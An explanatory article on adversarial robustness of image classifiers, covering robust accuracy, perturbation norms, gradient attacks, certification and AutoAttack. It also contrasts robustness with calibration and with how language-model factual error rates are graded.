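# What adversarial robustness measures, and how it differs from accuracy, calibration and factual error rates

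## Classifiers, language models and how they are scored

Adversarial robustness is how well a machine-learning model keeps giving correct outputs when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. It is defined most exactly for image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. In the early 2010s, researchers found that a change too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel an image it had labeled correctly. They named such altered inputs adversarial examples.

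Adversarial robustness is a separate quantity from standard accuracy (how often a model is right on ordinary inputs), calibration (whether its confidence matches how often it is right) and the factual error rate (how often it answers a question wrongly). Although people often group all four under reliability, a model can do well on one and badly on another. Understanding why requires some knowledge of image classifiers and language models.

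### An image as 3,072 numbers

An image classifier is a function that takes the list of numbers that make up a picture and returns one score for each category, or class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust classifiers, writes this as $f:\mathbb{R}^d\to\mathbb{R}^C$, where $d$ is the number of values in the input and $C$ is the number of scores. An ordinary classifier has no score for "none of these", so a classifier of animals and vehicles will predict one of its classes even when given a photograph of a teapot.

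Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs that Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton put together. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, with 6,000 in each of ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship, truck). The classes do not overlap. The truck class includes only big trucks, and neither it nor the automobile class includes pickup trucks.

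Every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a 32 × 32 image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Each is a whole number from 0 to 255, but researchers usually divide by 255 so that all values lie between 0 and 1. This is why the literature uses fractions such as 8/255. On CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues let the adversary change each value by up to 8/255, about 0.03, because no change of that size should alter the true label. This limit equals eight brightness steps, so a red value of 120 could become anything from 112 to 128.

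### Training, testing and standard accuracy

A classifier's output for those 3,072 numbers depends on its parameters, the adjustable values inside the function, which often number in the millions. Training sets these parameters by running labelled images through the classifier and computing a loss for each image, a penalty that grows as the classifier favours wrong classes over the correct one. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the average loss, and repeats these steps many times.

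CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images (1,000 per class). The test images are kept out of training because a large network can fit its training images almost perfectly and still do worse on new ones.

Standard accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the model gets right, and the error rate is the remainder. Krizhevsky lists a neural network with an 11% test error rate among the early results. Its standard accuracy is therefore 89%, or 8,900 of the 10,000 test images. Picking classes at random would get about 1,000 right. Standard accuracy doesn't measure how sure the network was of each label, or how close each image came to getting a different label.

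### Confidence

The raw scores can be numbers of any size. To read them as probabilities, researchers usually pass them through a formula called softmax, which raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the score for class $k$. If the only classes are cat, dog and frog, with scores of 3, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. The prediction is "cat", and the confidence is the probability of that class, 84%.

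Softmax guarantees that the results are positive and add up to one, but not that they are correct as probabilities. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) explain in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Doubling all three scores in the example raises the confidence in "cat" from 84% to 98% but leaves the prediction, and therefore the accuracy, unchanged.

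### The gradient

Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the parameters. The same calculus can be used with the parameters held fixed, to compute how the loss would change if each of the 3,072 input values rose slightly. The resulting list of 3,072 slopes is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Slightly raising a value with a positive slope, or lowering one with a negative slope, increases the loss, so the slopes together give the direction in which to change the image to push the classifier towards error.

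Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack. It moves every value by the full permitted amount $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its slope:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

In this formula $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the parameters and $L$ the loss.

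Goodfellow and colleagues explain why steps this small matter with the simplest case, a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the inputs. If the 3,072 weights have an average size of 0.01 and each input moves by 8/255 in the harmful direction, the score moves by 8/255 × 0.01 × 3,072, or almost 1. That can be enough to change a close decision. If each input instead moves by the same amount in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel, and with weights of equal size the score typically moves by under 0.02, about 55 times less.

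Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not weighted sums, behave enough like them for the attack to work on them too. Their clearest demonstration, however, used a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. The one-step attack raised this to 99%. The permitted change was 0.25 on the 0–1 scale, about eight times the CIFAR-10 limit, but the digits are nearly pure black and white and people could still read them easily.

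### Average case and worst case

Ordinary training and testing deal in averages over typical inputs, meaning inputs of the kind the model trained on. In symbols, the aim is a low value of

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big],$$

the expected loss on an image $x$ with label $y$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an adversary inside the brackets:

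$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the perturbation set, which contains the changes the adversary may make, such as shifting every value by at most 8/255. For each image, the formula takes the most damaging permitted change $\delta$, then averages over images. "Worst case" therefore means the worst permitted change to each image, while the images themselves are still typical. A model with a good worst-case score may fail completely on a picture unlike anything in the test set.

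*How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which accurate image classifiers were far more vulnerable to deliberate attacks than to random changes. The researchers split CIFAR-10 into two-class problems, such as airplane against cat, and trained a separate network on each. Median standard accuracy on test images was 95.80%, but a gradient-based attack found a change that produced a wrong label for 89.96% of the images. For each of these vulnerable images, the researchers drew 2,000 random changes, up to twice as large overall as the smallest successful attack. At least one of these changes produced a wrong label for only 0.17% of the vulnerable images. That figure rose to 2.57% with random changes up to five times the size of the smallest successful attack, and to 40.57% with changes up to ten times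 its size.

Sutton and colleagues also proved a reason for this in a simplified setting. When an image lies near a flat boundary between two classes, the chance that a random change moves it across the boundary shrinks exponentially with the number of input values, and even a small photograph has thousands. So a tester who sees no errors after adding random noise to the images has learned very little about what an adversary could do.

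Corruption robustness is an average-case measure, because no one chooses the defect to suit the particular image and model. Croce and colleagues score it as the mean accuracy on images with noise, blur and similar defects, over all types and severities. These images may look far worse than any adversarial example.

The worst-case standard counts an image as a failure if even one permitted change defeats the model, however rare that change is. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, consider this overly conservative and propose ignoring a small fraction of the perturbation set, so that a model has to withstand most changes instead of all. That seems reasonable when the changes come from weather or a cheap camera. It helps much less against an attacker who can compute the gradient, because the attacker will find the rare change that works.

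### Language models, abstention and graders

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text. It writes a reply piece by piece, choosing each piece according to probabilities it computes from the text so far. It can answer a factual question with any text, including "I don't know", rather than scoring a fixed list of classes.

Researchers test factual knowledge with questions that have one short, checkable answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 such questions, including who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Wei and colleagues describe the questions as "adversarially collected" because the question writers kept only those that OpenAI models had got wrong in at least one of four replies. This differs from the sense of "adversarial" used above, because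 the questions, though hard, are the same for every model, and nobody rewords them to defeat the model under test. A model's SimpleQA score is an average over this fixed set.

A model's reply can be correct, wrong, or an abstention, in which the model declines to answer. Some tests explicitly invite abstention. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces a question about the year in which the philosopher Paul Redding introduced a certain phrase, with instructions that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Models do not always abstain when invited to. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

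They trace the habit partly to scoring. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a blind guess at a birthday has about one chance in 365 of earning the point, and "I don't know" has none. Guessing is then always the better policy, and a test that reports only the share of correct answers cannot distinguish a model that guesses from one that holds back. *KGHaluBench*, a 2026 test of what models know about particular entities, reports that Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both answered 38.80% of the questions correctly, but Llama was wrong on 30.00% and Gemma on 58.67%. By subtraction, Llama abstained on 31.20% and Gemma on 2.53%. However, a model that declines half of what people ask is not much use to them, and GPT-5-Mini declined 49.67% of the questions.

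Each reply has to be sorted into one of the three outcomes. This is trivial for a classifier, since the predicted class either matches the label or does not, but free text needs judgement. For example, "Wout Weghorst" and "Wout Weghorst scored at 83' and 90+11'" are the same answer to a question about a football match, but a program that compared the two strings letter by letter would reject one of them. Test designers therefore usually give the job to a second language model, the grader, which sees the question, the reference answer and the reply. The grader's instructions can be detailed. Under those in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), the grader accepts "115k" for a certain figure but not "113k", and counts a wrong statement as wrong even if the model hedged it with "I think".

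Graders seem to apply such rules fairly well. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the grader on two, though they did not study its performance formally. The rules vary more between tests. If a question asks for a day, month and year, the reference answer is October 23, 2018 and the model replies "October 2018", the SimpleQA definitions count the reply as not attempted, because it lacks part of the answer and contradicts none of it. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 questions, has a fourth grade, "partially correct", for accurate replies that are not detailed enough. The instructions in *Cortex* (2026) put "incomplete" replies under incorrect and "too vague" ones under not attempted, so a grader could defend either grade for this one. A language model's error rate thus depends partly on the grading rules, more than an error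 rate on CIFAR-10 does.

Standard accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it gets right under every change in the perturbation set. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right, and expected calibration error is the usual summary of the gap. The factual error rate is the share of all questions, including those the model declines to answer, to which it gives a wrong answer. The denominator of a hallucination rate may differ between benchmarks.

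## What adversarial robustness means for an image classifier

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They had expected a good image classifier to tolerate tiny changes, since a tiny change does not turn one object into another. To test this, they took an image and a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change that made the network give the image that label while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. They found such a change for every image they tried, and people could hardly tell the altered pictures from the originals. In one set of examples, an early neural network for photographs called AlexNet labelled every altered picture an ostrich.

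Szegedy and colleagues also compared their adversarial changes with random noise on handwritten digits. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel, on the 0–1 scale, reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise about sixteen times as large made the digits barely readable to people, yet 51% of the predictions were still correct.

The search by Szegedy and colleagues measures how small a successful change can be. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues instead fixed the size of the change and counted the errors. They justified a fixed limit by pointing out that many image files keep 8 bits per value, which discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not react to differences smaller than that. A shift of about the smallest step in such a file was enough to change the label that GoogLeNet, another photograph classifier, gave to an image.

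Mądry and colleagues then trained networks to resist the worst permitted change. Researchers call this a min-max problem because the trainer chooses parameters to minimise the same loss that the adversary maximises. The team attacked the training images at every stage and adjusted the parameters on the attacked versions. Their attack repeats the one-step gradient method several times, and after each step it moves any value past the limit back to the limit. The resulting CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unmodified test images correctly, and 45.8% when a 20-step attack could shift each value by up to 8/255.

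### From one image to robust accuracy

The definition starts with a single image $x$, its correct label $y$ and the score $f(x)_c$ that the classifier gives each class $c$. Croce and colleagues call a change $\delta$ a successful adversarial perturbation if

$$\arg\max_{c} f(x+\delta)_c\neq y\quad\text{and}\quad\delta\in\mathcal{S}.$$

A change to an image counts as adversarial if and only if it belongs to the perturbation set $\mathcal{S}$ and the model's prediction for the altered image is wrong.

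Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no successful perturbation exists. For $n$ images,

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_c f(x_i+\delta)_c=y_i\ \text{ for every }\delta\in\mathcal{S}\Big],$$

where the bracket is worth 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not.

The adversary can always leave the image unchanged ($\delta=0$), so robust accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy. The two are equal if the adversary has no other option, as *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) points out. Enlarging the set of allowed perturbations can lower robust accuracy but never raise it. A robust accuracy such as 45.8% therefore has no definite meaning without a stated perturbation set.

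Nobody can measure robust accuracy by testing every allowed version of each image. With a limit of 8/255, each of the 3,072 stored values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 settings, which gives up to about $10^{3780}$ versions of one picture. Researchers run attacks, such as the AutoAttack collection that RobustBench uses, and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, while a mathematical proof that covers all allowed versions gives a certified lower bound.

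*Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) applies the same idea outside classification, to models that predict a number by giving a band of plausible values. It surrounds each data point with an adversarial region and defines adversarial risk as the probability that some part of the region falls outside the band.

### Two ways to limit the change

Most research on image classifiers limits the size of $\delta$ with a norm, a formula that reduces a list of numbers to a single size. The $\ell_\infty$ norm ("ell-infinity") is the largest change to any one value, ignoring its sign:

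$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon$$

The CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 per value is of this kind. It lets the adversary alter all 3,072 values at once.

The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance, extended to 3,072 dimensions:

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2}\le\varepsilon$$

Under this limit, an adversary can change a few values a lot or many values a little. RobustBench sets the limit at 0.5 for CIFAR-10. An adversary who changes only one value can move it by half the brightness range, or about 127 steps. If the adversary changes every value in the image equally, each can move by only 2.3 steps.

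Each limit allows some changes that the other forbids. Changing one value by 127 steps stays within the $\ell_2$ limit but far exceeds the $\ell_\infty$ limit. Changing every value by eight steps stays within the $\ell_\infty$ limit but gives an $\ell_2$ distance of 1.74, more than three times the $\ell_2$ limit. A model can therefore do well under one limit and poorly under the other. The limits also vary with the dataset. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, RobustBench allows only 4/255 per value.

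### What the adversary knows

A threat model also specifies what the adversary knows. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes two extremes. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters and training data, and can therefore compute the gradient. A black-box attacker knows none of this but can submit images, sometimes only a limited number, and see the labels the model returns. The paper also distinguishes targeted attacks, which must produce a particular wrong label, from untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong label. Robust accuracy as defined above measures resistance to untargeted attacks.

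Black-box attackers can do surprisingly well by training their own network, altering images to fool it, and then using those images on the real target. Szegedy and colleagues tried this with two small digit classifiers of different sizes. Images altered to fool the larger network also fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time, while random noise with a greater average size caused no errors.

Mądry and colleagues measured how much this knowledge helps an attacker in three tests on CIFAR-10, with the same target network and the same limit on changes to the images. A seven-step white-box attack left the network with 50.0% accuracy. When they made the altered images using a separately trained copy instead, the target network's accuracy was 64.2%. When that copy had trained only on unmodified images, the target's accuracy was 86.0%, close to the 87.3% it reached without any attack.

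The three results are estimates of a single robust accuracy, because the definition covers every permitted change, whether or not a particular attacker would find it. A weaker attacker misses more of the successful changes, so the white-box result is the closest estimate, and the 86.0% is almost no evidence about whether successful changes exist. RobustBench assumes a white-box attacker for this reason.

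### A linear classifier on 3,072 inputs

The 55-fold gap between harmful and random shifts, mentioned earlier for a linear classifier, is easy to derive. Suppose that the classifier tells cats from dogs with the score

$$s(x)=b+\sum_{i=1}^{3072}w_ix_i,$$

answering "cat" when the score is positive and "dog" when it is negative. Each weight $w_i$ is either +0.01 or −0.01, and $b$ is a constant.

To push a cat picture towards "dog", the adversary shifts every value by 8/255 in whichever direction lowers the score. All 3,072 effects add up, so the score falls by

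$$3072\times\frac{8}{255}\times0.01\approx0.96.$$

If a fair coin decides the direction of each shift instead, about half of the effects raise the score and half lower it. The typical size of what remains, measured by the standard deviation, grows only with the square root of the number of shifts:

$$\sqrt{3072}\times\frac{8}{255}\times0.01\approx0.017$$

The ratio is therefore 3,072/√3,072 = √3,072, or about 55, and it increases with image size. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, it would be about 388.

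If a cat picture has a score of 0.9, its margin (the distance between its score and the decision threshold) is also 0.9. The adversary can lower the score by 0.96, which makes it negative, so the picture fails the robustness test. It would have passed with a limit of 7/255, which allows a drop of at most 0.84. It also passes under the $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5, which allows a drop of at most 0.28.

Random shifts of 8/255 will practically never change the answer, because at least 2,971 of the 3,072 shifts would have to be in the harmful direction. The probability of that is below 1 in $10^{580}$.

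Unequal weights make the ratio smaller in this example, because a few inputs then dominate the score. When $\ell_2$ distance measures the changes, however, the square root appears whatever the weights are. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proved that linear classifiers withstand random noise better than worst-case changes by a factor proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) derived similar bounds for classifiers with curved boundaries between classes, provided the curvature is limited.

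It is less clear whether the example explains what happens inside deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues thought it did, arguing that such networks behave almost linearly near an image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this on networks made up of many linear pieces. An image and its adversarial version lay on different pieces, and the path between them crossed more bends than a path in a random direction. That counts against the claim that deep networks fail because they are too linear. Thousands of small pushes can still add up in a network that isn't perfectly linear, though, and the one-step attack does work on deep networks.

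### Stability without correctness

A classifier that answers "cat" to every picture is perfectly stable, since no change to an image alters its answer. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 cats among its 10,000 test images, so this classifier has a standard accuracy of 10%. Its robust accuracy is also 10%, because it labels the cat images correctly under every permitted change and mislabels all the others even when they are unchanged.

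Some measures of robustness would give a perfect score to a constant classifier, which assigns every image the same label. In *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017) define a classifier's robustness radius at an image as the distance to the nearest input that it labels differently, regardless of whether either label is correct. They observe that only a constant classifier can guarantee a minimum radius everywhere, since any classifier that uses two labels has a boundary between them, and inputs beside that boundary have almost no radius. They therefore use a second measure, astuteness, which is the same as robust accuracy: the share of examples that the classifier both labels correctly and keeps stable within a given radius.

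When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against a strong attack, the networks fell into the "always cat" pattern, predicting one fixed class for every image, even though ordinary training would have made them accurate. Predicting a single class was the easiest way for such a small network to reduce its worst-case loss.

A classifier can also fail in the opposite way, with perfect accuracy but almost no stability. In an example from Fawzi and colleagues, each image has 5 × 5 pixels and shows either one vertical or one horizontal line. Every pixel is 0.02 brighter in the vertical-line images and 0.02 darker in the horizontal-line images. If each pixel of the line has brightness 1 before this shift, the pixels of a vertical-line image add up to 5.5 and those of a horizontal-line image to 4.5. A linear classifier that adds up the pixels and compares the total with 5 makes no mistakes.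 But lowering every pixel of a vertical-line image by slightly more than 0.02 makes the classifier label it horizontal, although the line has not moved. A classifier that used the line's direction would have the same standard accuracy and easily resist this change.

### Changes that alter the right answer

Robust accuracy compares each new prediction with the original label $y$, which makes sense only if $y$ is still correct for the altered image. If the limit is 0.5 or more per value, an adversary can turn every picture into the same grey rectangle, as Mądry and colleagues point out. Any classifier gives all these rectangles the same label, so its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 could not exceed 10%, however good the classifier is.

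A subtler problem arises when the altered image has a new correct label. Suppose someone adds strokes to a handwritten 3 until it really is an 8, and the classifier answers "8". Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found that published definitions disagree about such cases, because researchers compare the new prediction with different things:

- the classifier's earlier prediction, in which case the answer "8" is a failure because it has changed;
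- the correct label of the original image, in which case "8" is a failure because the original was a 3;
- the correct label of the altered image, in which case "8" is right.

Diochnos and colleagues recommend in general comparing the model's prediction with the correct label of the altered image, since only a mismatch with that label guarantees that the model has made a mistake. But testers usually have no labels for altered images, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes. An attack may produce thousands of new images for each model, and a person would have to label each one.

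Keeping the permitted changes small avoids this problem. If no permitted change can alter the correct answer, the original label is correct for every image in the perturbation set, so a program can do the scoring. All three definitions then agree for images that the model classified correctly before any change.

The assumption that an attack leaves an image's correct label unchanged does not always hold. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) examined 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images that a leading robust network had misclassified. Based on the judgements of people and GPT-4, it classed 727 (28%) as invalid, because the attack had made the labelled object impossible to make out or added what looked like an object from another class. People's accuracy on the 2,629 images was about 25% lower after the attack than before it. The paper reports average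 human accuracy of 90.46%, close to the ceiling it extrapolates for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. If that ceiling is right, 100% robust accuracy is not a realistic target, and a network near 90% may already match people.

### Rotations, stickers and other changes outside the set

A photograph shifted sideways by one pixel looks the same to a person, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that for most images the change is large under any of the usual norms. A pixel value at the edge between a white truck and a dark road, for example, can change by most of the brightness range. A rotation has the same effect, and a sticker changes a few values by a large amount. These changes all exceed an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, so a model could misclassify every rotated picture without lowering its robust accuracy under that limit.

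Gilmer and colleagues tested the handwritten-digit network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken when changes were limited to 0.3 per pixel. When they altered the background without any limit but left the digit intact, accuracy fell to 0%. They also drew a random straight line across each image, which requires no knowledge of the network, and typically needed six tries to cause an error.

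The definition also permits a set made up of rotations or stickers. A tester could allow every rotation of up to ten degrees and count an image as a success only if the model labels it correctly at every angle. Whether this tests adversarial robustness depends on where the angle comes from. If an attacker looks for the worst angle, the worst-case definition applies. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, report that one German standard treats resistance to rotation and shifting as a kind of corruption robustness, which is natural if the angle comes from a badly mounted camera.

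The same survey quotes a draft international standard that defines robustness as the degree to which an AI system maintains its performance "under any circumstances". No test can cover every circumstance, and robust accuracy is measurable because it covers very few of them.

### Images that were wrong before the attack

If the model misclassifies an unaltered image, that counts as a failure, since the adversary can choose to change nothing. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits an ordinary image and hopes for a mistake.

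In the CIFAR-10 results of Mądry and colleagues, the network got 1,270 of 10,000 test images wrong with no attack and 5,420 wrong under the 20-step attack. Assuming that the attack never corrected a wrong answer, it caused 4,150 of the 5,420 failures, and the other 1,270 (23%) would have happened without it. The attack's success rate is 4,150 divided by the 8,730 images that the network classified correctly beforehand, or 47.5%. This is easy to confuse with the 54.2% of all images that the network gets wrong under attack.

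Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a defence that raises the ordinary error rate makes the test set attack easier. Robust training often raises this error rate, as a later section describes.

### Do real attackers keep their changes small?

Gilmer and colleagues counted more than fifty defence papers with much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a randomly drawn image and may change it only within a small norm limit. Many of these papers cited security as their reason, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing example of a real system whose attacker would have to make changes that no one could notice.

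The most common example in the literature was a stop sign altered so subtly that a self-driving car would misread it, though a person would not. But someone who wants to cause a crash can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down without knowing any machine learning. People who illegally stream a boxing match crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers don't mind the visible changes. Spammers who hide text in images create the images from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to.

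They also complained that progress within small limits had not carried over to other kinds of attack, as the background experiment illustrates. According to the paper, which Goodfellow co-wrote, he and his colleagues had meant the norm limit as a toy problem that was easy to score and whose solution might generalise. The best methods instead optimised the score itself. Unless a researcher knows what the attacker can do, they wrote, "increasing robustness has no clear relationship to security". Goodfellow disagreed on one point, arguing that the ordinary error rate is also a poor guide to security because attackers look for errors that are easy to find and repeat, even if those errors are rare among ordinary images.

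Croce and colleagues accept part of the criticism, calling robustness to small norm-limited changes "necessary but not sufficient". It is necessary by definition, because robust accuracy can only stay the same or fall as the set of allowed changes grows. If a model scores 5% against an attacker limited to changes within 8/255, it cannot score more than 5% against an attacker who can make all those changes and also rotate the image. It is not sufficient because a model that scores 70% against the first attacker might still score zero against the second. Croce and colleagues add that robust networks have uses unrelated to security, such as providing a better starting point for training on new tasks.

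Robustness under the norm limit is necessary only when the attacker can make small, precise changes to every pixel. Someone who uploads a file to get past a content filter can do that, so a low score is a warning for the filter's operator. Someone who paints over a road sign can't control individual pixels, so testing how a car would handle that tampering requires a perturbation set of painted, covered and missing signs.

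## How benchmarks measure and report robust accuracy

Robust accuracy has an exact definition, but nobody knows its exact value for most large classifiers that resist attack. For the linear classifier described earlier, a single calculation gives the largest possible drop in the score, so there is no need to check every permitted image. Neural networks have no such shortcut in general. Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly under the usual norm limits is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method solves every case without its running time growing extremely fast as networks get larger. Exact methods exist, but they do not scale to the networks evaluated on benchmarks.

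### Upper and lower bounds

Suppose a classifier labels 9,000 of 10,000 test images correctly, and an attack then finds permitted changes that make it mislabel 3,000 of those 9,000. Robust accuracy is at most 60%, because the attack may have missed permitted changes that would cause errors on some of the other 6,000. Running more attacks can lower this upper bound but not raise it.

Certification gives a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving, for particular images, that no permitted change alters the label. In the linear example, no permitted change can lower the score by more than about 0.96, so every cat picture with a larger margin is certified. Proofs are harder for deep networks. A simple method computes the range that each internal value can take, layer by layer, but does not track how the values depend on one another. Suppose that a network computes the same quantity twice, as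 $a$ and $b$, with both between −1 and 1, and that its final score is $a-b+0.1$. The score is always 0.1, so the label never changes. A method that uses only the ranges has to allow for $a=-1$ and $b=1$, which would give −1.9, so it cannot certify the image.

If certification succeeds for 4,000 of the 10,000 images, the true robust accuracy lies between 40% and 60%. According to Croce and colleagues, certified figures are often far too low, especially for networks not trained for certification. RobustBench reports only upper bounds because these are usually much closer to the truth. A lower bound also depends on the software that produces the proof. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of robustness testing, reports that the SoundnessBench project found bugs in three established verification programs.

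### How attacks miss adversarial examples

The repeated gradient attack of Mądry and colleagues, known as projected gradient descent (PGD), became the most popular test of robustness, but a network can pass it without being robust if its gradient is useless to the attacker. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to one of a few levels before classifying the image. Most tiny changes then have no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero, but a change that pushes values across a rounding threshold may still produce a wrong label.

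Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) called this problem obfuscated gradients and showed that it was widespread. According to Talluri, they broke seven defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference.

Gradients can also vanish by accident, as Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, explain. PGD usually tries to increase the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the classifier gives the correct class. The gradient of this loss with respect to the image is

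$$(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the raw score for class $i$. When the classifier is almost certain of the correct class, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_i$ is close to 0, so all the terms nearly disappear.

The earlier scores of 3, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and frog gave "cat" a probability of 84%. Multiplying the scores by 100 leaves the prediction unchanged but reduces the probability of "dog" to about $10^{-87}$. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic cannot represent a number that small, so the computer stores zero. The gradient is then also zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found almost exactly this fault in a published CIFAR-10 network, whose gradient was zero for nearly every input value, making PGD ineffective. Dividing all the network's scores by a constant, which changes none of its predictions, gave a much more accurate estimate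 of its robust accuracy.

PGD also requires the tester to choose a step size. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size, the loss usually stopped rising after a few iterations, so a 1,000-step attack is not necessarily a strong one.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks with fixed settings that leave the tester nothing to tune.

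AutoAttack begins by running Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that starts with large steps and automatically shortens them when progress slows. It takes 100 steps. On CIFAR-10, the initial step size is 16/255, twice the permitted limit of 8/255, so a single step can move a pixel value from one end of its permitted range to the other. The attack checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving and the step size was not halved at the last check. Each time it halves the step size, it resumes from the image with the highest loss found so far.

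Auto-PGD then runs again with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), "logits" being another name for the raw scores. Its basic form is

$$\text{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. For a cat picture with scores of 3, 1 and 0, the DLR is −(3 − 1)/(3 − 0), or about −0.67. It is still −0.67 when all the scores are 100 times larger, so inflated scores no longer hide the direction of attack. The value is negative while the classifier is right and becomes positive once it is wrong. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant that aims at nine wrong classes in turn, which on CIFAR-10 means all of them.

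Changing the loss made more difference than adjusting the step size. Croce and Hein compared the attacks on 43 networks. With cross-entropy, the most successful fixed-step version of PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%, and Auto-PGD left 54.00%. With DLR, the figures were 50.47% and 48.53%.

The third attack, Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, and succeeds if that change is within the limit. It also targets nine wrong classes, one at a time. FAB may add little in practice, since *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits it because it posed no threat to the models tested.

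Square Attack comes last and uses no gradient. It makes random changes to square patches of the image, checks the classifier's scores, and keeps the changes that bring the image closer to being misclassified, with up to 5,000 queries per image. A defence that only masks the gradient gives no protection against it.

Each attack runs only on the images that earlier attacks failed to break, which saves time because one successful change is enough to fail an image. The documentation of RobustBench by Croce and colleagues gives an example with 50 images and only the two Auto-PGD attacks. The network labelled 46 images correctly before any attack. The cross-entropy attack broke 19 of these, and the DLR attack broke one more, leaving 26 of the 50 images, a robust accuracy of 52%. The counts of 19 and one cannot be used to compare the strength of the attacks, because the DLR attack ran only on the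 27 images that the cross-entropy attack had failed to break.

A basic PGD attack on the same 50 images gave 58%. Weaker attacks overstate robust accuracy by widely varying amounts. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 51.31% for one training method under 50-step PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, dropping FAB and cutting the number of steps from 100 to 40 raised the scores by only about half a percentage point.

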